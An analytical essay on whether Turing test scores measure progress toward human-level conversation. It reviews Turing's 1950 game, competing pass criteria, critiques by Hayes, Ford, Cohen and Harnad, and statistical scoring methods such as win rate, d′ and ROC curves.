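# The Turing Test as a Graded Measure of Progress Toward Human-Level Conversation

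## The imitation game and the numbers Turing attached to it

The Turing test is an experiment in which a person converses by text and tries to tell whether a human or a machine is answering. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Enthusiasts have run it as a contest for chatbots since the early 1990s, and more recently researchers have run it with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These experiments usually produce a number, such as the share of judges who took the machine for a person. Turing's proposal can help us judge whether that number measures how close machines have come to human conversation, but he was surprisingly vague about scoring.

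### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game played only by people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about hair, he might describe strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing. The answers travel by teleprinter (two linked typewriters) so that C can't judge by voice.

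Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks what will happen, and whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. He replaces "Can machines think?" with these two questions, the second of which compares two error rates.

The text-only channel separates intellectual from physical abilities, since Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for lacking skin or a voice. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions range from a request for a sonnet to a chess problem. One asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After half a minute, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error at first, but later in the paper he explains that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

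Some commentators have concluded that the machine must pretend to be a woman, because the man in the first game does. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play B, and in a radio discussion two years later he described a machine that has to pretend to be a man. Most experimenters have followed the simpler reading, in which the machine imitates a human of either sex.

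Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. He treated success as evidence that a machine thinks, but conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose, just as a man pretending to be a calculating machine would give himself away by being slow.

### Two-party and three-party tests

Modern papers call Turing's interrogator, who asks the questions and gives the verdict, the *judge*. A *witness*, Turing's own word, is either of the hidden parties, human or machine. In a *three-party test*, which is the 1950 game, the judge talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. In a *two-party test*, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine.

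Turing also described two-party versions of the game. In the 1950 paper, he mentioned the game "with the player B omitted" and likened it to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. In 1952 he took part in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, he imagined during the discussion a jury whose members each question one hidden player. He wanted real people among the players because jurors afraid of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person could otherwise answer "machine" every time.

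The main difference between the formats is that a two-party score depends on how trusting the judge is. In a two-party test, the judge can compare the witness only with a general idea of how people write. A judge who calls everyone human gives every machine a perfect *fooling rate*, the share of its conversations in which judges call it human, and a judge who calls everyone a machine gives every machine zero. In a three-party test, the judge can ask both witnesses the same question and compare their answers, knowing that exactly one witness is a machine. General trustfulness no longer helps the machine, and a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

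The drawback of the three-party format is that the result depends on two witnesses, so a person who types short, bored replies can lose to a mediocre machine. Even so, Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, report that in their earlier experiments this format was harder for machines.

### A forecast for the year 2000

Later in the 1950 paper, Turing predicts that in about fifty years computers will play the game so well that "an average interrogator" will have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He specifies a storage capacity of about 10⁹, which by his definition means a billion binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of the day stored about 165,000 binary digits.

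Judges who are right at most 70% of the time are wrong at least 30% of the time. If one leaves out "I believe" and "in about fifty years", Turing's sentence therefore looks like a rule that a machine passes by fooling 30% of the judges for five minutes. Warwick and Shah read it this way and describe their version as putting Turing's words "more simply". By that rule they declared in 2014 that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

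The sentence containing the 70% figure is a forecast, not a standard for passing the test. Its place in the paper is good evidence of this. Turing asks about error rates in the first section, where he sets up the game, but gives no figure there. The 70% appears in the sixth section, where he says he will begin by explaining his own beliefs. The forecast also includes a memory size of 125 megabytes, which nobody proposes as a limit for machines taking the test.

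In the HuffPost article *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* (2014), Copeland also uses Turing's dates to argue that reaching the 30% level is not the same as passing the test. Turing expected a machine to reach that level by about 2000, but did not expect one to pass until at least the middle of the twenty-first century. The later date comes from the 1952 radio discussion. As Proudfoot explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing said there that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing may simply have become more pessimistic between 1950 and 1952, but that would not change the evidence in the 1950 text.

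The forecast still has some use. It describes an intermediate stage, so Turing clearly thought that a machine could do better or worse at the game before it passed. He did not say that the stages were evenly spaced, or that a machine at 30% had made any particular fraction of the progress needed to pass.

### Three ways to pass

The 30% mark, which is in doubt, is one of three standards in use for passing the test, and they can give different results for the same machine. Suppose a machine plays 100 three-party games and the judges pick it as the human in 35 of them. Its *win rate*, the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, is 35%. It passes under the 30% rule but fails if the standard is a win rate of 50%. Under Turing's comparison with the man-woman game, the result depends on how often the men fool the judges, so the men have to play first. The machine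 passes if they succeed in 25 games out of 100, but fails if they succeed in 40.

The 30% rule is appealing because it is definite. It contains the only percentage and the only time limit in Turing's paper, and Warwick and Shah defend it as strictly faithful to what he wrote. They accept that a longer test might be stronger, but point out that Turing said five minutes. They also quote his 1952 remark that a "considerable" portion of a jury must be taken in, which fits a third of the jurors at least as well as half.

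However, they applied the rule to a looser game than the one Turing described. Ten of the 30 judges (33%) failed to identify Goostman, but that count includes judges who marked themselves unsure, whereas Turing's interrogator has to choose. The judges could also mark both witnesses as human, so the contest had three players but lacked the forced choice that gives a three-party test its 50% baseline.

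Critics of the rule mostly complain that it misreads Turing's text. Murray Shanahan, quoted by Imperial College London in *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, said that Turing never set a 30% boundary. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), points out that judges who are right 70% of the time still do far better than guessing, so Turing was predicting success at a much easier test than the real one.

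Shieber's own standard is that judges must do no better than chance, because a judge can only guess if the machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. This is probably the most common reading among experimenters today. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) defines passing this way, as the point where a human interrogator cannot tell machine responses from human ones. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a recent Finnish-language experiment, applied this standard. Its 36 final verdicts were almost evenly split, with 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, and the model met the preregistered pass criterion.

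Small samples are a weakness of this standard. In 1976 the philosopher James Moor, quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025), asked whether the judge's chance of being right is "significantly greater than 50 percent". The score needed for statistical significance depends on the number of games. With 36 forced choices, judges would need to be right 25 times, or 69%, before a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level ruled out guessing. A machine could then pass even if judges correctly identified it two times out of three, because there were too few games to rule out guessing. The Finnish result does not have this problem, since its raw figures are near one half, but a bare report that judges did not beat chance may well have it.

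Very high win rates are also hard to interpret. Some recent language models have won well over half of their three-party games. Judges who pick the machine as the human 70% of the time can tell the two witnesses apart fairly reliably, but they mislabel them. Such a rate shows that the machine is good at fooling judges, but strictly speaking, a machine indistinguishable from a human would win only about 50% of the time.

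The man-woman comparison uses no fixed number. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland calls the opening game "part of the protocol for scoring the test", disagreeing with those who treat it as a distraction. Proudfoot agrees, and says in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that the machine does well enough if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man does. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion and treat the 70% figure as a separate prediction.

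This seems to be the best of the three readings of the 1950 paper, because it is the only one Turing puts as a question about the game. But it is awkward as a procedure. It requires a second experiment, and Turing gave no estimate of how often the men would succeed. The pass mark would also depend on the men's acting talent and on what judges believe about men and women. If the men fooled only one judge in ten, a machine could pass at 10%, far below even the disputed 30%. The comparison agrees with the 50% standard only if the men are so good that judges can only guess.

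The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings, which Turing fixed for his prediction but left open for the test. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes further in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (2019). He calls the 30% figure a "throwaway remark" and requires a machine that nobody could tell from a real pen-pal, for a lifetime if necessary. By that standard, no percentage from a five-minute test would count as a pass.

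### The average interrogator

Turing's forecast concerns an "average interrogator", and the meaning of "average" affects whose verdicts count toward the score. The usual reading is a non-expert. Copeland in 2000 took the word to exclude computer scientists, psychologists and others with relevant training, and Turing said on the radio that the jurors should not be experts about machines.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, offers two reasons why Turing might have wanted ordinary judges rather than experts. The first is that experts are biased against the machine. In a 1948 report, Turing had observed that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. The second is that Turing was interested in a change of public opinion, which ordinary judges would reflect better than specialists. He expected that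 by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing wrote of "an average interrogator" in the singular, which Kabbach instead takes to be mainly a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many judges' verdicts. Turing did write in 1950 of using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they are right, and in 1952 he wanted each jury to judge many times. On this reading, judges' different ideas of what normal conversation looks like are noise that averaging smooths out. Kabbach also holds that true indistinguishability means 50%, and suggests that Turing chose 70% as a reasonable goal for a task that was already hard enough.

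The two meanings of "average" are compatible, as Kabbach says, but they can produce different scores. Suppose that five of ten judges are right in 90% of games and the other five in 50%. The mean is 70%, which just meets Turing's forecast, although no single judge performs at that level. If the five more accurate judges are programmers, someone who reads "average" as "non-expert" would exclude them, and the figure would drop to 50% for the same machine.

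Kabbach's argument about the statistics is persuasive, since a single verdict proves nothing. The argument does not settle which population the judges should come from, and he acknowledges that Turing said almost nothing about that.

### ELIZA

The worry that ordinary judges are too easy to fool is nearly as old as chatbots. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' remarks back to them. As Shieber explains, it repeated what the user had typed with some of the pronouns changed, and occasionally added a stock phrase. Such a program can respond to a complaint about "my brother" by asking about "your brother" without any information about brothers. The therapist's role hides this lack of information, because nobody expects that sort of therapist to volunteer facts.

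Some people nonetheless credited the program with understanding. This tendency to see human intelligence in simple programs is now called the *ELIZA effect*. Gonçalves argues that Turing had already noticed it when he wrote in the 1948 report that playing chess against a machine feels like pitting one's wits against something alive. Weizenbaum called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". In Gonçalves's view, this changed the question from whether a machine could learn to converse to how simple a program can be and still mislead people.

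Shieber concludes that, under the 30% rule, one could argue that ELIZA fulfilled Turing's prediction some 35 years early. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion indicates, the interrogator in the test knows that one of the witnesses is a machine and is trying to identify it, unlike people who chat with a program in ordinary circumstances. The machine also has to withstand this scrutiny over many trials. ELIZA's reputation rests largely on casual users, so it is weak evidence of how the program would do under questioning.

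An experimenter can measure how well a machine scores with only pronoun swaps and stock phrases by putting ELIZA among the witnesses and giving the judges the usual instructions. A newer system's result means more if it is well above ELIZA's score than if it is merely above zero.

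## The objection that the test is all or nothing

Comparing a chatbot's score with ELIZA's is useful only if a score short of passing is informative. Several critics in the 1990s argued that a machine either passes the Turing test or fails it, and that its builders can't tell from a failure how close they came or what to work on next.

The philosopher Blay Whitby states the objection in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997). Turing described a game, and Whitby thinks that commentators who renamed it a test turned it into an operational definition of intelligence, which defines intelligence by a procedure for detecting it. Such a definition does not show what partial success would look like or give direct guidance on how to succeed. Whitby calls it "worse than useless" for guiding research at an early stage, presumably because every early system fails and researchers need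 to know which failures are promising.

Whitby also points out that ELIZA was comparatively good at deceiving people without being any closer to intelligence than more sophisticated programs. This is a fair point, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that the test is all or nothing, because it implies that programs can be better or worse at deception. Ranking programs by how well they deceive people may still not show which are closer to intelligence.

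The objection was still current in 2014. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the 30 judges at the event where Eugene Goostman supposedly passed, complained in Communications of the ACM that the Turing test is "too much of an all-or-nothing test" and does not measure progress. But the organisers had just announced a percentage, so anyone who makes this objection has to explain what is wrong with that percentage.

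### One slip in ten

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford return to the game in which a man pretends to be a woman. They think a man who failed to seem feminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose, and they conclude that the game "can test only for complete success".

They give no calculation, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. A conversation contains many remarks, and each one lowers the chance of finishing without a slip. A man who slips in a tenth of his remarks and a man who slips in half of them will both lose nearly every game, so the results alone would hardly distinguish them, even though the first is a far better impersonator.

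But "almost always" allows exceptions, so over thousands of games the better impersonator would win a little more often. Hayes and Ford also require more of the machine than Turing did, because they treat his 70% as the machine's success rate instead of the judges'. Their example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The game can measure partial success, but the score may barely change during much of a machine's progress toward human-level conversation.

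### Finding no difference

Hayes and Ford's other argument is that a pass would be hard to interpret. They say psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. Psychologists call this error confirming the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is no difference to find. If a judge cannot tell the machine from the human, there may be no difference, or the judge may have asked poor questions, and the verdict would be the same in both cases.

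As an example, Hayes and Ford cite research by the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women tended to distinguish crimson from scarlet where men would say "red". A judge who knew this could catch a man who would fool another judge, so a good male player would have to know it too. Since researchers could always discover another such difference, they conclude that the game has no stable endpoint.

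Judges' accuracy can depend heavily on how demanding the test is. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges faced the same language model in a simple test and a more demanding one, with no special prompting to make it seem human. They were right in 28 of 41 simple tests (68%) and 27 of 29 demanding ones (93%).

An experiment that is too small, or whose judges aren't trying, can also miss a difference. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, acknowledge both possibilities and included ELIZA to check that their judges could detect a difference. The judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 54% of two-party conversations, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. But the statistical uncertainty ran from 44% to 63%, and the judges called real people human 67% of the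 time, significantly more often than GPT-4.

Equivalence testing is a partial remedy. The experimenter decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a program that simulates students at work, uses this method. In 852 judgments, 71 people tried to tell the program's work from that of real students and were right 52.8% of the time. Their d′, a measure of how well judges separate two classes apart from any general bias toward one answer, was 0.15, where zero means they can't separate them at all. The data ruled out a difference larger than the chosen margin of 0.3 (p = 0.038). For an unbiased judge, a d′ of 0.3 means being right about 56% of the time.

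This is better evidence than a bare failure to beat chance, but the experimenters chose the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids that choice by giving the tightest margin the data support. For *BEAGLE* that would be about 0.29, so the program only just met the experimenters' margin. The calculation also appears to treat all 852 judgments as independent, although each person made about twelve. If some people were better at the task than others, the real uncertainty could be larger, and a 10% increase would be enough for the program to miss the margin.

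Equivalence testing also doesn't improve the judges' questions. A tight margin limits how much difference these judges could detect with the questions they asked, but Hayes and Ford would still want to know what a cleverer judge might have found.

Another way to avoid this problem in a three-party test is to look for a win rate above 50%. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested whether judges picked the machine as the human significantly more than half the time. They did with GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, provided it had a *persona prompt*, instructions on which human character and style to adopt. This is a positive finding, so it doesn't depend on confirming a null hypothesis. It shows that these judges could not reliably identify the human, although a more skilled judge might have.

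Hayes and Ford go further and say that experiments of this kind "cannot measure anything". That doesn't follow, because the null-result problem arises when someone declares that a machine has passed. Before that point the judges do detect a difference, and an experimenter can count how often. The argument gives us good reason to distrust announcements of success, but not lower scores.

Gonçalves finds Hayes and Ford's criticisms compelling against practical experiments but anachronistic as a reading of Turing, who he thinks was presenting a thought experiment. This defense may clear Turing, but it doesn't help people who have run the experiment and published a score.

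### Goals and tests

The computer scientist Paul Cohen took up the complaint about ten years after Hayes and Ford, but focused more on what researchers learn from failing. He compared an attempt at the Turing test to an unsuccessful job interview. The candidate gets the same uninformative rejection letter as almost everyone else, and can't tell whether the problem was their qualifications, something they said or the shirt they wore. Cohen concluded that the Turing test is a goal rather than a test, because a test should help people find out what went wrong. Landing on the moon was also a distant goal, but engineers could check their progress at every step.

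Cohen also thought that a test nobody can pass provides no information. The cognitive scientist Robert French makes a similar point in *Peeking Behind the Screen* by imagining a test of strength in which people must lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody passes, so the test is useless for finding out who is strong. French believed that a rigorous Turing test was like this, because only something with a human body and a human life could pass it.

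Cohen thinks a good challenge is only slightly out of reach and gets harder as the technology improves. His main example was robot soccer, which Alan Mackworth invented in the early 1990s. The long-term goal is to beat the human world champions within fifty years. Early games took place on a ping-pong table, and teams without robots could compete in simulation. A committee made the rules harder from year to year, at one point removing the special lighting over the pitch. Even the first teams, which were not very competent, had to play whole games.

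Cohen also proposed his own challenge, "Handy Andy", named after a student who sold term papers to classmates. The program has to write a five-page report on any subject. He expected that in the first year it would misunderstand many requests and stitch its reports together from web pages. Later it might ask the user what the request meant and organise the material better, and eventually it would do some original writing. He preferred poor reports on every subject to excellent reports on a few, because developers can build on that breadth.

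Both examples give partial credit, but neither measures the remaining distance to the goal. A robot soccer team's wins over every other robot team don't show how far it is from beating the human champions. Handy Andy has become too easy in its original form, since language models now write five-page reports on almost any subject. Cohen would change the rules, which he wanted organisers to do often. A rising standard is good for motivating researchers, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare, so they are a poor way to plot progress.

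Cohen did value the breadth of the Turing test, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argued that anything that could win the imitation game fairly could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. Success in the game would therefore predict success at other tasks. A machine might still fail at conversation and be good at other tasks, so failure would predict very little.

The 2026 experiment by Jones and Bergen supports Dennett's view of failure. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only minimal instructions, had a win rate of 21%, while ELIZA had 23%. Their scores were similar even though GPT-4o can write software and translate between languages, and ELIZA can't.

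Dennett's claim about success is harder to apply to such a short test. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with minimal instructions and 73% with the persona prompt, which told it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. The model had the same knowledge and ability to reason both times. Dennett had in mind a much harder test than five minutes of chat, so this result doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his argument can't justify treating a high score on a short test as evidence of general ability.

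### Fooling people and making progress

Harnad defends the Turing test, properly understood, but he is even more dismissive of percentages than its critics are. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, Harnad (1992) says that "how well one can fool someone is not a measure of scientific progress" and calls talk of percentages "just numerology". He compares the goal to building an aeroplane. A machine that can only taxi along the ground is not a plane, and gliding matters only if the design can scale up to powered flight.

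The comparison with flight partly weakens Harnad's argument. As Hayes and Ford describe it, the Wright brothers solved lift, stability, control and power-to-weight ratio as separate problems, one at a time. An engineer can make progress on any of these before the whole machine flies. Counting how many onlookers mistook the machine for a bird would have been far less helpful. Harnad is right that fooling people is a poor measure, but that doesn't mean partial progress can't be measured.

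Harnad himself allows for degrees, though of another kind. His hierarchy in *Minds, Machines and Turing* starts with "toy" fragments of human ability, then rises to everything a person can do as a pen-pal, and then to everything a person can do with a body. Levels above these also require the machine to match the internal workings of a human. A machine moves up by matching more of what humans are and do, not by fooling a larger share of the judges at one level.

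### The part of the objection that survives

The claim that the test is all or nothing is false if taken literally. In Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, one character says that the test doesn't claim to give a clear-cut yes or no, and counts this as an advantage. Repeated experiments produce intermediate numbers, such as the win rates of 21%, 36% and 73%.

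The serious version of the objection is that nobody can tell from such a number how much progress remains or what to fix. GPT-4.5's two scores are good evidence for the first part. A developer who saw only the 36% score might have guessed that reaching 50% would take another generation of models, but changing the instructions was enough.

Experimenters can learn what to fix by asking judges to explain their verdicts, so the critics overstate their case on this point. In the 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges who identified ELIZA as a machine mostly cited unnatural replies and a lack of awareness of context. Those who identified GPT-4 or its predecessor GPT-3.5 often said that it was forcing a persona or was too informal. These comments give a developer more information than Cohen's rejection letter does. However, the information comes from the comments and not from the percentage,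 and some judges in the 2026 experiment could offer only a gut feeling. A developer who acts on the comments may also make a model's weaknesses harder to detect without reducing them.

A graded measure of progress toward human-level conversation would ideally have the following properties, though one that has only some of them can still be useful:

- It separates better systems from worse ones along the whole range, including systems that still fail badly and systems close to the human level.
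- Equal differences in the score stand for equal differences in ability, which makes it an *interval scale*, and the human level has a defined place on it. Without both, nobody can calculate what fraction of the distance remains.
- The same system gets roughly the same score from different judges and against different human opponents.
- The results show developers which abilities fell short.
- The test covers any subject that people can talk about, so that a narrow trick doesn't earn a high score.
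- A high score predicts good performance at something other than the test.
- Anyone who claims that a system has reached the human level can say how large a difference the data rule out and how hard the judges looked for one.

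## How verdicts are turned into a score

Experimenters usually want to combine the verdicts from a Turing test into a single score. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two machines differently. Much of the difference comes from how they treat the judges' verdicts on real people, which the most popular score ignores.

### Fooling rate

In a two-party test, the experimenter can simply count how often judges took the machine for a person:

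fooling rate = "human" verdicts on the machine ÷ all verdicts on the machine

Jones and Bergen (2023) call the percentage of verdicts that judge a machine to be human the "success rate" in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* and the "pass rate" in their later work. The same percentage can be calculated for human witnesses, who usually score well below 100%. In the 2023 experiment, judges called them human 66% of the time.

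Without that human score for comparison, nobody can separate how human the machine seemed from how readily the judges said "human". Jones and Bergen had this problem on their website, which often paired judges with an AI because no other person was online. Users' comments suggested that after facing several AIs in a row, they expected another. Jones and Bergen therefore excluded the 2,104 games, out of 6,845, in which the judge's last three opponents had all been AIs.

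Judges' habits also change over the years. Jones and Bergen think people scored only 67% in the 2024 experiment because judges had come to expect more of AI systems. They also think judges will mistake more people for machines as those expectations rise. If so, a machine's fooling rate could fall from one experiment to the next even if the machine stayed the same.

A fooling rate of 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test. Judges would produce it by tossing coins, but judges who can't tell machines from people may still favor one verdict. If they say "human" 67% of the time regardless of whom they are talking to, a machine indistinguishable from people will have a fooling rate of 67%. GPT-4's 54% in the 2024 experiment was above 50% but below the rate at which judges called real people human.

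Published pass rules often set the wrong threshold for two-party tests. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* caps a machine's best possible result at 50%, which is right for three-party games but too low for the two-party results it discusses. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) also uses 50% for three-party tests, but its two-party rule is too strict. It requires that no judge identify the machine, or at most one in ten under a relaxed version, and real people would fail both versions.

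### Win rate

The three-party score looks almost the same:

win rate = games in which the judge picks the machine as the human ÷ all games

Judges who trust easily don't raise the machine's score in this format, so 50% is a meaningful benchmark. If the two witnesses are indistinguishable, the machine will win half its games on average however the judge chooses, provided the experimenter assigns the two positions at random.

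The win rate is an average over judges, so it doesn't show how they differ. It is 50% if everyone guesses, but also if half the judges always spot the machine and the other half never do. An experimenter can only tell these situations apart by having each judge play several games.

### Detectability

Detectability brings the verdicts on humans back into a two-party score. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, define it as

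detectability = ½ (p(H|H) + p(M|M))

where p(H|H) is the share of humans that judges label human, and p(M|M) is the share of machines that they label machine. The fooling rate is 1 − p(M|M). In their conversation task, judges read transcripts and labelled 66% of humans and 47% of machines correctly, so detectability was ½ (0.66 + 0.47) = 0.565. Perfect detection would give 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal imitator as one for which both shares are 0.5, but detectability is 0.5 whenever the shares add up to 1. For example, judges who call 70% of humans and 70% of machines "human" are right about 70% of the humans and 30% of the machines. Judges who call everyone "human" also produce a detectability of 0.5. This is a reason for caution, because their verdicts don't distinguish humans from machines, and the cause may be how the judges answer rather than how well the machine imitates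 humans.

The stated range of 0.5 to 1.0 is also slightly wrong, because the score can fall below 0.5. When two AIs talked to each other, judges called Meta's chatbot Blenderbot human 67% of the time, but they called people talking to people human only 64% of the time. The resulting score is ½ (0.64 + 0.33) = 0.485.

The overall figure of 0.565 also averages over different conditions. When a person and an AI were talking to each other, judges labelled 68% of the people and 56% of the AIs correctly, an average of 0.62. When the speakers were both people or both AIs, judges labelled 64% of the people and 43% of the AIs correctly, an average of 0.535. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that judges are better at comparing speakers than at assessing them one by one.

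### Sensitivity, or d′

Detectability still depends somewhat on how trusting the judges are. For example, a cautious panel that labels 84% of humans and 84% of machines correctly would give a detectability of 0.84, while a trusting panel that labels 98% of humans but only 50% of machines correctly would give 0.74. Yet both panels may be equally good at telling humans from machines, and the trusting panel may just need less evidence before it says "human".

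Signal detection theory separates how readily a judge says "human" from how well the judge can tell humans and machines apart. It assumes that each conversation gives the judge an impression of how human the witness is, and that these impressions form two bell curves, one for machines and another, normally higher on the scale, for humans. The judge says "human" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. With a stricter cut-off, the judge catches more machines but also rejects more people. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and moving the cut-off does not change it.

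For a two-party test the formula is

d′ = z(p(H|H)) − z(fooling rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The cautious panel's d′ is then 1.99 and the trusting panel's is 2.05, so they are practically equal. In the conversation task of Zhang and colleagues, where the fooling rate was 53%, the calculation is 0.412 − 0.075, or about 0.34.

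GPT-4's result in the 2024 experiment also comes to 0.34, from z(0.67) − z(0.54), while ELIZA's is 1.21. The matching scores don't show that GPT-4 was as convincing as the mixed pool of nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, because their judges only read transcripts, whereas GPT-4's judges could ask it questions. The formula corrects for a bias toward one answer, but not for differences in task difficulty.

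In a three-party test the judge has two impressions and picks the witness who seems more human. The difference between two varying impressions varies more than either one does, by a factor of √2, which leads to

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2), or equivalently d′ = √2 × z(1 − win rate)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a share. ELIZA's win rate of 23% in the three-party experiment by Jones and Bergen means that judges were right 77% of the time. As z(0.77) is 0.739, ELIZA's d′ is about 1.05. GPT-4.5 without its persona prompt won 36%, for a d′ of 0.51. A win rate of 50% gives 0, and the 73% that GPT-4.5 reached with the persona gives −0.87.

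Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, attribute negative d′ values to sampling error or to subjects giving the opposite response to the one they intended. Neither explanation fits GPT-4.5, since its win rate was significantly above 50% and there's no reason to think that most judges clicked the wrong button. The judges told the witnesses apart but mislabelled them. Indistinguishability corresponds to d′ = 0, so a machine can fail to reach it with a d′ either above or below 0.

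d′ has the advantage of putting two-party and three-party tests on the same scale. A two-party d′ of 0.34 corresponds to a three-party win rate of about 41%. The conversion is rough because a judge with two witnesses can ask both the same question and may form sharper impressions.

The formula also assumes that both bell curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider this assumption particularly suspect, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no verdicts alone. It looks doubtful for the Turing test too, because human witnesses may be chatty, bored or hostile, whereas a model with a fixed prompt probably behaves more uniformly. If the widths differ, d′ will shift with the judges' cut-off.

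Perfect scores cause another problem, since z(1) is infinite. An earlier version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) reports live three-party tests of GPT-3.5 in which judges were right every time, a result that no finite d′ fits. Experimenters usually add small constants before computing d′, as Jones and Bergen did in 2023, but then the value for a near-perfect panel depends partly on the constants.

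### Confidence ratings

All the scores so far give a verdict the same weight whether the judge is nearly certain or can barely decide. Jones and Bergen asked judges to rate their confidence in each verdict, using a scale from 0 to 100 in 2023.

The 2023 experiment used these ratings to decide which machine a judge would meet next. Each version of a model collected wins and losses weighted by confidence, and versions with better records tended to get more games. This made the search for a good prompt efficient but left the weaker versions with very little data. The best GPT-4 prompt played 855 games, while one GPT-3.5 version played only 21, so its 5% fooling rate comes from a single fooled judge.

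A 2024 study cited judges' confidence as evidence that they weren't guessing, since those who called GPT-4 human were 73% confident on average. But all of those verdicts were wrong, so while the ratings suggest that the judges had formed an opinion, they don't show that the judges could tell GPT-4 from a human.

Confidence ratings are useful for comparing results at several cut-offs. Suppose judges rate 100 people and 100 machines as "surely human", "probably human", "probably machine" or "surely machine". The numbers of people given each rating are 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the numbers of machines are 20, 30, 30 and 20. If only "surely human" counts as a human verdict, the judges accept 40% of people and 20% of machines. Counting "probably human" as well raises these figures to 70% and 50%. If everything except "surely machine" counts, they rise to 90% and 80%.

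Plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity. An area of 0.5 would mean that judges can't tell humans from machines, and 1 that they always can. With straight lines between the points, the area in this example is 0.635. The area also estimates how often judges would choose correctly between one human and one machine, as in a three-party test, so the machine in this example should win about 36.5% of such games.

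Unlike d′, the straight-line area doesn't require bell curves of any particular shape, and ratings let the experimenter check whether the two curves are equally wide. But people use rating scales differently, so one judge's 90 may be another's 60. An experimenter who pools ratings from hundreds of judges who each played one game can't correct for that.

### Time until detection

A machine that judges recognise only after twenty messages seems better than one they recognise after the first. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) built a score on this idea in *Spot The Bot*. They assumed that people would eventually recognise every chatbot and tried to estimate how long it took.

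Deriu and colleagues had chatbots talk to one another, mixed these conversations with human ones, and showed crowdworkers only the opening exchanges, usually the first two, three or five. The workers labelled each speaker as human, bot or unsure. Different workers read the different lengths, so that seeing a shorter extract couldn't influence anyone's verdict on a longer one. The researchers had also tried letting workers decide when they were sure, but found the workers' behaviour too erratic.

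The labels don't show exactly when a bot gives itself away. If a worker labels a speaker a bot after five exchanges, the giveaway could have come in any of the five. If the worker doesn't, the bot has lasted at least five exchanges, but nobody knows how many more it would have lasted. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they handle it with survival analysis. Deriu and colleagues used the same method to estimate the probability that each bot was still undetected at each conversation length. They could also check whether bots with fluent, sensible or specific replies lasted longer, which helps developers decide what to fix more than a percentage does. From the same labels they computed a pairwise rating, a score based on many head-to-head comparisons, as in chess.

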